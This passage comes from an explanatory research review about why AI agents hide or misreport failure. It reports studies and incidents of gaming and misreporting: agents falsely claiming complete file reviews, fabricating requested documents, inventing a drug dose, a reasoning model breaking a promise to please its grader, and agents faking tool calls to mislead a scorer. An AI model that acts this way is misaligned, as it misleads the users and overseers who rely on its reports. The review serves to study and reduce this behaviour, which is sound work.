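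Feng, Goodman and colleagues call this side effect collateral credit in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). In their main task, Countdown, a model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each of four given numbers once and equals a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that ended by truthfully reporting failure. Then they trained it for 300 steps with an outcome reward and no drift penalty, and repeated that second stage 20 times with different random seeds.

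Every resulting model attempted the same 20 problems, chosen because the starting model had failed them and said so. Across the 20 runs, the share of problems solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the admission rate (the share of failed attempts in which the model acknowledged the failure) ranged from 26% to 90%.

Other settings gave similar results, with some exceptions:

| Model and task | Runs | Admission rate | Solve rate |
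|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, different algorithm (PPO) | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% |

In the main experiment, the starting model admitted 67.7% of its failures on these problems, and the 20 trained models averaged only slightly less, at 62.8%. Ten were above the starting rate and ten were below it, so the training had an unstable effect on honesty rather than steadily reducing it. A developer who ran the training once could have concluded that it makes models more honest or much less honest, depending on luck.

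The spread might have been exaggerated by choosing problems on which the starting model had admitted failure, but the range was 12% to 88% on 80 other problems. Feng and colleagues counted admissions by searching for phrases such as "unable to find". A person checked 97 cases and agreed with the search's label in 80. In the groups of examples meant to contain admissions, the person accepted every admission the search found.

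Trivial differences in training made the runs diverge. Splitting each batch of training data differently changes how the computer rounds its sums but not the underlying mathematics. Six such splits gave admission rates from 19% to 85%. Feng and colleagues also restored a half-trained model exactly and continued its training ten times, changing only the random draws. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

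This isn't specific to admitting failure. Behaviour that doesn't affect the reward tends to drift unless something else in training keeps it stable. When the fine-tuning examples included "Thanks for the question" at random, the phrase's frequency after later training ended up anywhere from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after 300 steps.

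Not recognizing a failure doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to reporting it either. Feng and colleagues stopped failed attempts at the point where a report could begin and let the model continue. Inserting a message that the answer was wrong made no clear difference to how often the model admitted failure, but supplying the first two words of a typical report raised admissions by 14 percentage points.

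### Does the shared penalty explain the changes?

The credit penalized admitting failure in all 517 groups that had both successes and failures. This follows from how the method works, so the count confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how much it matters.

To measure the penalty's effect, Feng and colleagues shielded the words of the failure report from it. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding raised the admission rate in every pair, by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger experiments didn't confirm this increase. On Countdown, the admission rate rose by an average of 5.2 points in an experiment with 15 new pairs and 4.5 points in another with 20 new pairs. On the shortest-path task, it fell by an average of 0.6 points across 20 pairs. All three results are compatible with no effect, but the larger Countdown experiment is also compatible with an increase of up to 15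 points, so a modest effect remains possible.

Neither shielding nor completely removing the penalty for failed attempts clearly made the runs more alike, and removing the penalty lowered the solve rate by about six points. Collateral credit is a real pressure, but this evidence suggests it is weak compared with the random differences between runs.

Results from longer runs and larger models are less reassuring than the main average. Three of the 1.5B models continued to step 600, where their admission rates were 4%, 0% and 0%. Some of that drop came from changes in wording, since a broader search still found admissions in 10% to 22% of failures. Five 7B models had rates ranging from 0% to 92% at the same step. These are too few runs to establish a trend, but admissions may decline at different speeds, and step 300 may have been too early to see the decline.

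### Keeping the model near its starting point

Feng and colleagues reduced the instability with reference anchoring, a method that brings back the drift penalty for failed attempts. The penalty applies to every word of a wrong answer in a valid format, but not to correct answers. They set the penalty's coefficient, β in the formula above, to 0.04.

On Countdown with the 1.5B model, anchoring cut the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs from 18.9 percentage points to 8.9, but it also lowered the solve rate by six points. Unanchored models at a similar solve rate had a standard deviation of 13.9 points, so part of the greater consistency came from slower learning. On the shortest-path task, anchoring reduced the spread by about 70% and the solve rate by eight points.

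Anchoring helped the 7B model more than the 1.5B model. Across 19 pairs of 7B runs, it reduced the standard deviation from 28 points to 9 and raised the solve rate by seven points. The average admission rate was 80% with anchoring and 32% without it. A broader search for admissions put the rates at 84% and 52%, which is still a large difference. Since anchoring holds a model near its starting behaviour, this suggests that ordinary training did reduce admissions at 7B, even though it hardly changed the average at 1.5B.

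Anchoring also affected what the 7B model did when it failed to admit a mistake. False claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, while wrong answers with no comment fell from 21% to 2%. Most of the remaining unadmitted mistakes were therefore false claims of success, which are more harmful.

The method preserves the starting model's behavior, so a model that seldom admits failure would stay that way. Anchoring only the last few words, where the admission appears, had no detectable effect, but anchoring the failed reasoning before it worked about as well as anchoring the whole answer. This may be why the method can reduce accuracy, since the model must also change its reasoning to solve more problems.

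An obvious alternative is to reward admissions directly, but this works only if the model still makes some. In coding experiments by Feng and colleagues, rewarding accurate reports did not restore them once the model had stopped producing them. Reply D is hard to reinforce for the same reason when the agent hardly ever writes it.

### When a model learns what the judge rewards

An evaluator that reads the answer can have a more direct effect on its wording. For example, the Qwen model mentioned earlier learned to add assurances of success to simulated tool output. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), an LLM judge's ratings of format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality made up nine-tenths of the reward, and automatic checks supplied the rest where available.

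The model gave assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also raised its scores by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

The developers kept the automatic checks partly because flattering words can't influence them. They also told the judge to require an exact match for content with one right answer, such as the text of a file, so that praise there would not raise the score. The judge saw only the prediction, not the reasoning behind it. These measures suit a task with a known correct output.

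Training may also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its evaluator rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

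The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader (the automatic evaluator used in training) rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences. The documents described blocked tasks in which an agent could either break a rule in secret or honestly admit failure.

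Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so, in about 300 attempts per condition:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

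The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. In tests on coding style, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely. Their behavior changed much less when other authorities conflicted, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the late version hadn't simply become more suggestible.

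Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table. The documents that favoured completion barely changed its behaviour, while those that favoured honesty led it to keep its promise in most attempts. This is encouraging if a developer's evaluator actually rewards honesty, but worrying if it only appears to.

The honesty comparison covers two points in a single training run, and OpenAI didn't release either version as a product. The documents may also have made honesty more salient in general, since both sets lowered promise-breaking in the early version. Even so, the result suggests that a scoring gap could spread beyond the replies that training has sampled and scored, which are the only ones the formula covers. For example, a model that believes graders prefer replies that sound complete might act on that belief in tasks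 where no one has ever scored a failure report. Applying the result to failure reports is conjecture, since the experiment implanted the beliefs and did not test whether training with a biased evaluator would produce them.

### A disputed result with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues claimed to show in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that ordinary training makes models more convincing to people but no more accurate. Their models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs. If the result held in general, it would be the strongest evidence that rewarding approval teaches models to hide failure.

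*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the story task. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check which answer was right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story. In about 86 to 88% of cases, that wasn't enough to answer the question. With the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

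Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. Even so, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so it also depended on details other than the missing text.

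The critics reran only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the study with people. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They argue that the original experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces misleading behaviour, and the evidence on the story task supports them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, the explanations were often unconvincing, and people tended to mark themselves as unsure. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this part, so it is unclear how much the same flaws affected it.

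The faulty version of the story task resembles the invoice example. The model couldn't find the answer, just as the agent can't open the files, and the evaluator couldn't check what the model wrote. An honest model would have said that the text was too short to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues argue that the model instead learned to guess and to hide its lack of information with invented quotations and facts. But both studies scored accuracy and persuasion, so neither shows whether training made admissions of ignorance rarer. A better experiment would still withhold the information, allow "I can't tell from this text" as an answer, and count how often the model gives it before and after training.

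## Do today's models hide failure in the way this pressure would predict?

Current agents do often hide unfinished work, as the pressure would predict. In a 2026 test, twelve models reported on an incomplete file review, and in four out of five reports they either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. It is much less clear that scoring taught the agents to do this. OpenAI suspects that rewards contribute, and one experiment supports the idea indirectly, but several other explanations fit some of the evidence.

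### Reviews with unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, OverclaimBench, in which agents review sets of files and each report is compared with a record of the files the agent opened. It has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, checking a company's server set-up, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next block of work. Each set has 100 to 519 files. All the tools work and all the files are present, so these agents could have finished the job, unlike the agent with the locked invoices. The instructions also ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

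Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the reports from those runs against a list of the unread files. It classified a report as an explicit overclaim if the agent claimed to have read files it never opened, an omission if the agent didn't claim this but also didn't mention the gap, and an admission if the agent said its review was partial. Overclaims and omissions, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, made up 80.4%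 of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of these: explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82.0% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.0% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
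| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit overclaims but usually didn't mention the gap, so a developer who counted only false statements would wrongly rank it as the most honest model.

In one extreme overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but told the user that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra made a subtler omission. It truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not say that it had read from only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report on the proofs, in which it listed what it had read line by line and called 113 unread files "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

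Few agents put the work off as reply B does. Five of the 100 Qwen runs at first delivered nothing and ended with a message that the review was still under way. These are the study's closest cases to the empty commitments described earlier, but they don't appear in the table because Smyth and colleagues ran them again.

To see what the false claims concealed, Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that read from every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%, and those that made no such claim but didn't disclose that their review was incomplete missed 42.0%.

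The agents that admitted a partial review did worst, missing 76.8% of the defects, partly because admissions were most common on the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. Their users at least knew that the rest still needed checking. But a developer who rewarded reviews only for the defects they found could give honest partial reviews the lowest scores. How strongly training would then discourage admissions depends on the scores within each task, which the pooled figures don't show.

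Better coverage reduced the number of misleading reports but didn't make the reports on the remaining incomplete reviews more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues compared 600 runs in which the agent had to delegate parts of the review to subagents (additional agents that report back to it) with 600 in which it couldn't. Delegation cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and misleading reports from 276 to 183, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

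These rates apply to demanding tasks, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and nested partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. When they ran the judge eight times on each incomplete review, it gave the same label every time for 91.1% of them, though it could still be consistently wrong.

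### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues examined reports from everyday work in SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. They took one report from each of 435 randomly sampled sessions and compared its claims with the record of the work. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning the record contradicted or did not support it. Of those, 100 contained two or more.

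The equivalent share in OverclaimBench is 54.6%, if misleading reports are counted among all runs instead of only the incomplete ones. The two figures measure different things, since Yang and colleagues checked every kind of claim about the work and Smyth and colleagues checked only which files the agent had read. The SWE-chat figure may be too low because some claims could not be settled from the record, and because developers may not have uploaded sessions they abandoned.

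Yang and colleagues also categorized a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported an observation such as a count or a test result, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited work or evidence to the wrong source, file or version. A few claims fell into more than one category.

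In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed. In another session, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next try.

These agents had done real work but drawn too strong a conclusion from it, which is different from claiming to have read 239 unopened files. Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated what the agent had done or when, which is the type of false claim OverclaimBench is designed to catch. The true share may be higher, because users notice a hanging plugin much more easily than an unread file.

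Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.29 further turns from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, but in a tenth of cases the agent needed more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the gaps in which the user was reading, testing or typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in a sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with broken software rather than the report. An evaluator who scores the report when it arrives sees neither the extra work nor the dissatisfaction.

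### Tasks that the agent cannot complete

The invoice task is impossible for the agent, which makes it more like the tasks in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something ordinary had gone wrong, and GPT-5 judged whether the agent told the user. No instruction encouraged the agent to lie.

| Obstacle | Agent hid the problem, average | Range across models |
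|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the information needed | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The document to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

With the similar file, an agent hid the problem if it answered from that file without telling the user. In the download tasks, some agents wrote a fake document, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as the real one. They did this in 22.3% of tasks when the download tool was missing and 45.0% when the document didn't exist. Guo and colleagues didn't count a fake if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote substitute documents too, but it consistently labelled them.

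Guo and colleagues call this behaviour upward deception, after employees who hide bad news from their managers. Under their formal definition, an agent does this whenever its final report makes the task look more successful than its record does, whether or not it intends to deceive.

The wording of the task explains some of the results. Many of the file-reading tasks told the agent to answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to admit failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem cut the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%.

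In a conference presentation of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a test that gave the agent a special tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file-reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. At least in the first case, the agent could usually recognise and report the failure once it had an obvious way to do so.

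### Did rewards teach models to do this?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed actions it hadn't taken, said it had finished tasks that it hadn't, and invented past experiences. OpenAI explains that models may learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning because successful attempts earn a high reward. It names another possible source, deceptive text in the data that models learn from before reinforcement learning.

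Smyth and colleagues cite this OpenAI document as attributing o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI's more cautious account describes how deception can arise in general and gives o3 as an example, without an experiment to show which source mattered for o3. It concerns graders that mistake a failed attempt for a successful one, and it doesn't mention length.

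OpenAI's attempt to fix the problem is better evidence that rewards matter. It gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting this. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

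In a sample of conversations meant to represent real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. Deception was far less common in ordinary use than in tests built to provoke it. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the improvement came from rewarding admissions. Even if rewarding admissions did reduce deception, that wouldn't prove that rewards had caused it.

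The improvement also seems patchy. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always reported when a document didn't exist, but it hid a broken file-reading tool in 62.5% of tasks, even though OpenAI had trained it with broken tools. OverclaimBench tested three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, and 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. If OpenAI kept the same kind of training, its effect did not carry over to long jobs that the agent could have finished.

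Smyth and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism, in which evaluators rate a report that discloses partial coverage below one that claims completeness. Training would then penalise disclosure itself. They say testing this was beyond the scope of their study.

Halstead and Westover give an example of when such a penalty could arise. A user asks for a certain method, the model uses a different one, and time is running out. The model can admit this or claim to have followed the instructions. A reward model that can't see the model's reasoning can't check the claim, so it would rate the false claim higher if everything else were equal. But if the answer is wrong, an admission of uncertainty might soften the penalty. By this logic, false claims should raise the model's score most when the answer looks good and the evaluator can't see how the model got it.

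The closest causal evidence comes from the o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues, described earlier. The late version's willingness to break a promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its reasoning in one selected run shows that it understood the conflict. It recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any lie as a failure, concluded that the grader would run tests, and decided to promise not to use the tool but use it anyway.

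Some of this attention to graders appeared without any implanted beliefs. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the late version of o3 answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a copy of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that the safety group Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Opposite beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style shifted the ordinary model's style by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating-trained model's by 86. In a similar comparison with Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Rewarding a model for fooling its tests can therefore make it more responsive to graders in general, though applying this to failure reports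 is still conjecture.

Agents have also tried to mislead a scorer directly. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. This is strong evidence that agents can act on what they expect a scorer to see, but gaming a hacking test is very different from summarising a file review.

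### Other explanations for false reports

An agent could give a false report without having learned that such reports score well. It may not know that it failed, it may have lost track of what it did, or it may be imitating the way people write reports. Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Rewards favour apparent success | False reports become more common during reward training, especially where evaluators can't check the work |
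| The agent doesn't know it failed | False reports occur where the evidence is unclear, and a plain sign of failure prevents them |
| The agent loses track of its record | False reports increase with longer records and more subagents, and most of the gaps are small |
| The agent imitates human reports | False reports are about as common before reward training as after it |

In many of the SWE-chat cases, the agent may not have known that it had failed. The agent that wrote "Done" had passed its tests and pushed its work, and may not have realized that it had used the wrong repository.

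Smyth and colleagues describe similar mistakes with the proofs. They gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the reports that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and said that every step had a justification when the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but haven't established, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

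Ignorance is a poor explanation for many of the failures Guo and colleagues saw. In one log, the agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may treat tool errors as minor glitches because they appear only as brief messages with no clear instructions on how to respond. That could explain why the reporting tool helped. However, Feng and colleagues found that telling a small model its answer was wrong made no clear difference to how often it admitted failure.

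Agents in OverclaimBench that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing track might explain a report that overlooks the last few files in a long review, but Claude Sonnet 5 can hardly have lost count in a run where it opened one proof out of 240 and used no subagents. All five sets of files also fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every commercial model tested. This rules out a simple lack of space, although a model can still make mistakes about text that fits.

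Delegation gives this explanation more support. The main agent may repeat a subagent's claim of full coverage without checking it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can do this. That would fit the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, where a higher share of incomplete reviews had misleading reports when subagents were required. But when Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 could choose whether to use subagents, they explicitly overclaimed in 55.8% of their incomplete reviews with subagents and 74.1% of those without. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models delegated more on some tasks than others.

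Imitation is the hardest explanation to assess. People usually write that they have reviewed the files after reviewing them, so a model that continues a report in the usual style will tend to claim completion. The effect of fixed answer formats fits this explanation, since the agent seems to fill in the expected answer whether or not it has one. Comparing the same model before and after reward training would test the explanation directly, but none of the three studies of how often agents misreport did this. Højmark and colleagues did compare two stages of training, and found that beliefs about the grader had a growing influence, which is difficult to explain by imitation alone.

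Smyth and colleagues also suggest that a model may falsely claim to have finished a task even if the evaluator doesn't prefer false reports. If the training tasks are easy enough for the model to finish every time, every claim of completion in training is true. The model then never learns in training to distinguish finishing the work from saying it has finished, and the difference appears only when a user assigns a longer job.

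This account and the reward explanation both predict more overclaiming on large tasks, because large tasks take more work to finish and are harder to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay based on its author's experience, describes AI systems that oversell their work and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. That observation supports both explanations equally, as does the trouble Smyth and colleagues had producing overclaims with simpler files.

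Reading a model's reasoning may not settle the matter either. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?*, a post about diagnosing suspicious behaviour, warns against concluding too quickly that a model is misaligned or merely confused. The commenter expects reasoning models to get better at seeming confused, and recommends experiments that change one factor at a time. For overclaiming, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same long reviews, scoring the first with an evaluator that sees only the report and the second with one that also sees which files the agent opened. If the first copy overclaimed more, the evaluator's limited view would be the cause.

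### Were the misleading reports longer?

None of these studies compared the lengths of honest and misleading reports, so they can't show whether length bias contributed to the behaviour, even if rewards did.

The examples Smyth and colleagues print suggest that a bias towards longer reports could favour honest ones on this kind of task. Claude Opus 5 left files unread in two reviews of the payments service. In one, it falsely claimed to have read all 221 files, in a statement of about 13 words. In the other, it admitted reading only about 100 in full, and the statement takes about 50 words because it explains which files it read, which it only searched and what it searched for. Smyth and colleagues chose these excerpts for their clarity, and the statements are only a small part of each report, so the examples can't establish a general pattern.

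Unlike on the invoice task, an honest agent has more to explain than a dishonest one after a partial review. An evaluator that rewarded only length would therefore favour Claude Opus 5's honest statement over its false one. If evaluators instead prefer claims of complete coverage, the claim itself is a more likely cause than length.

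## What happens when evaluators correct for length?

Correcting for length can stop reply B from beating reply A just because B is longer. It can't make an evaluator reward honesty, so a short promise may still score higher than a short admission of failure. Corrections can also have side effects, as in one training experiment where a length penalty left a model slightly more confident and much less accurate. Too strong a correction also penalises reply D, whose extra words are useful.

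### Estimating the result at equal length

The simplest corrections leave the evaluator alone and adjust its results afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval by fitting this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

Here m is the model under test and b is the fixed reference model. The first term compares their general strength. In the middle term, which covers length, L is the length of each answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how much the judge's verdicts on that model depend on length. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of request x. Dubois and colleagues estimate the win rate at equal length by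 deleting the middle term and recalculating.

To test the correction, researchers asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate rose from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed, while its corrected win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain that improvement (p = 0.07).

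Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same idea to people's votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and counts of headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model. They divided the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest effect of these features. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

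For the invoices, take the made-up scoring rule from earlier, in which honesty gives A 1 point and length gives B 1.2 points:

- with the length term: P(B beats A) = logistic(−1 + 1.2) = 55%
- without it: P(B beats A) = logistic(−1) = 27%

The correction works here because the evaluator gives credit for honesty. Without that credit, A and B only tie at equal length. If the evaluator instead takes half a point off for admitting failure, B still wins 62% of comparisons.

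A real regression also has to estimate the effect of length from data. If one model always sent A and another always sent B, every comparison between them would have the same gap in length, and the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from the difference between the models. Style control avoids this problem by estimating one length effect from votes on many models. But those votes are mostly on ordinary answers, where extra length may bring real improvements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. A length effect estimated from such answers could be too large or too small for failure reports.

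Failure reports also resemble a trick that Dubois and colleagues wanted to prevent. A developer could cut off a model's answers to requests that it handles badly, so that its losses coincide with its short answers. The formula would then attribute those losses to length, and the correction would hide them. To prevent this, they added a mild penalty that keeps φ small, so the formula attributes losses to the model before it attributes them to length. An honest agent produces the same pattern without trying to manipulate its score, because its shortest replies are the ones that admit failure. The penalty stops the correction from hiding those failures, but it could also leave part of a real bias against short replies in place.

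Hu and colleagues propose matching answers by length instead of using a regression. Their AdapAlpaca compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. For the invoices, it would compare A with S and D with B but never A with B, so it couldn't show whether an evaluator who sees both A and B would prefer A or B.

### Teaching a reward model to ignore length

The methods above correct a ranking of models. To change what a model learns, the developer has to correct the scores used in training.

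In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. They trained the sum of the two to predict the raters' choices. They also trained the length output to track answer length as closely as possible, and pushed the quality output's correlation with length towards zero. They then used only the quality output for reinforcement learning. At a given answer length, models trained this way scored better than models trained with a plain length penalty, though the researchers ran fewer experiments with the penalty.

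Zero correlation with length is a crude target, because longer answers in the training data may be better on average. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring the legitimate influence of length, and propose a correction that adapts to it. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* instead separates people's preferences about content from their requirements about length, a distinction that would matter if the user with the invoices had asked for a one-line update.

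Assuming the direction of the bias is also risky. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that existing reward models scored longer mathematics answers markedly lower, as the overcorrected models described earlier did. Penalizing length further would make those models worse.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, test each preference before correcting it. Suppose a reward model scores B above A. The method works as follows:

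1. Rewrite B at A's length, or A at B's length, without changing its meaning. A classifier checks that the meaning has survived.
2. Score the new pair. If the preference reverses in more than half of the rewrites, treat the original preference as length bias.
3. Retrain the reward model on the pairs that reversed, with A now marked as the better reply.
4. Add pairs of equal length in which one reply has worse content, such as missing or altered details, and train the reward model to prefer the other.

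Kim and colleagues report that this reduced length bias in the reward model and led to more concise answers from the model trained on it.

Shortening B to 20 words gives something close to S, although S leaves out the planned columns. If the reward model prefers A to S, the method attributes B's win to length and corrects the preference. If the reward model prefers S to A, the preference hasn't reversed, so the method keeps B's win as a preference about content. Ruling out length would be correct, but the reward model would still prefer an empty promise.

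### What rises when length is penalised

A developer can also keep the reward model as it is and subtract points for length during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) shows how this can replace one bias with another. Reward models respond to many correlated surface features, including how confident an answer sounds. When a developer stops rewarding one of these features, training still favours the highest-scoring answers, which may now score well because of another.

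They work this out exactly for a simple case. The reward is a weighted sum of length, confidence and real quality, each measured in standard deviations and normally distributed in the starting model's answers. Length has weight a in the reward and a correlation of ρ with confidence, and the drift penalty has strength β. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, removing the length term changes average confidence by

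−ρ × a / β

Suppose confident answers tend to be shorter because they leave out caveats, so ρ is −0.3. If a is 0.2 and β is 0.1, confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations, even though its weight in the reward hasn't changed. By the same formula, with the correlation between length and quality in place of ρ, quality falls if longer answers tend to be better.

In this simple case, removing a reward for length makes whatever an agent's short answers usually contain more common. That would help honesty if those answers are mostly admissions like A, but would do harm if they are mostly promises like S or unqualified claims of success.

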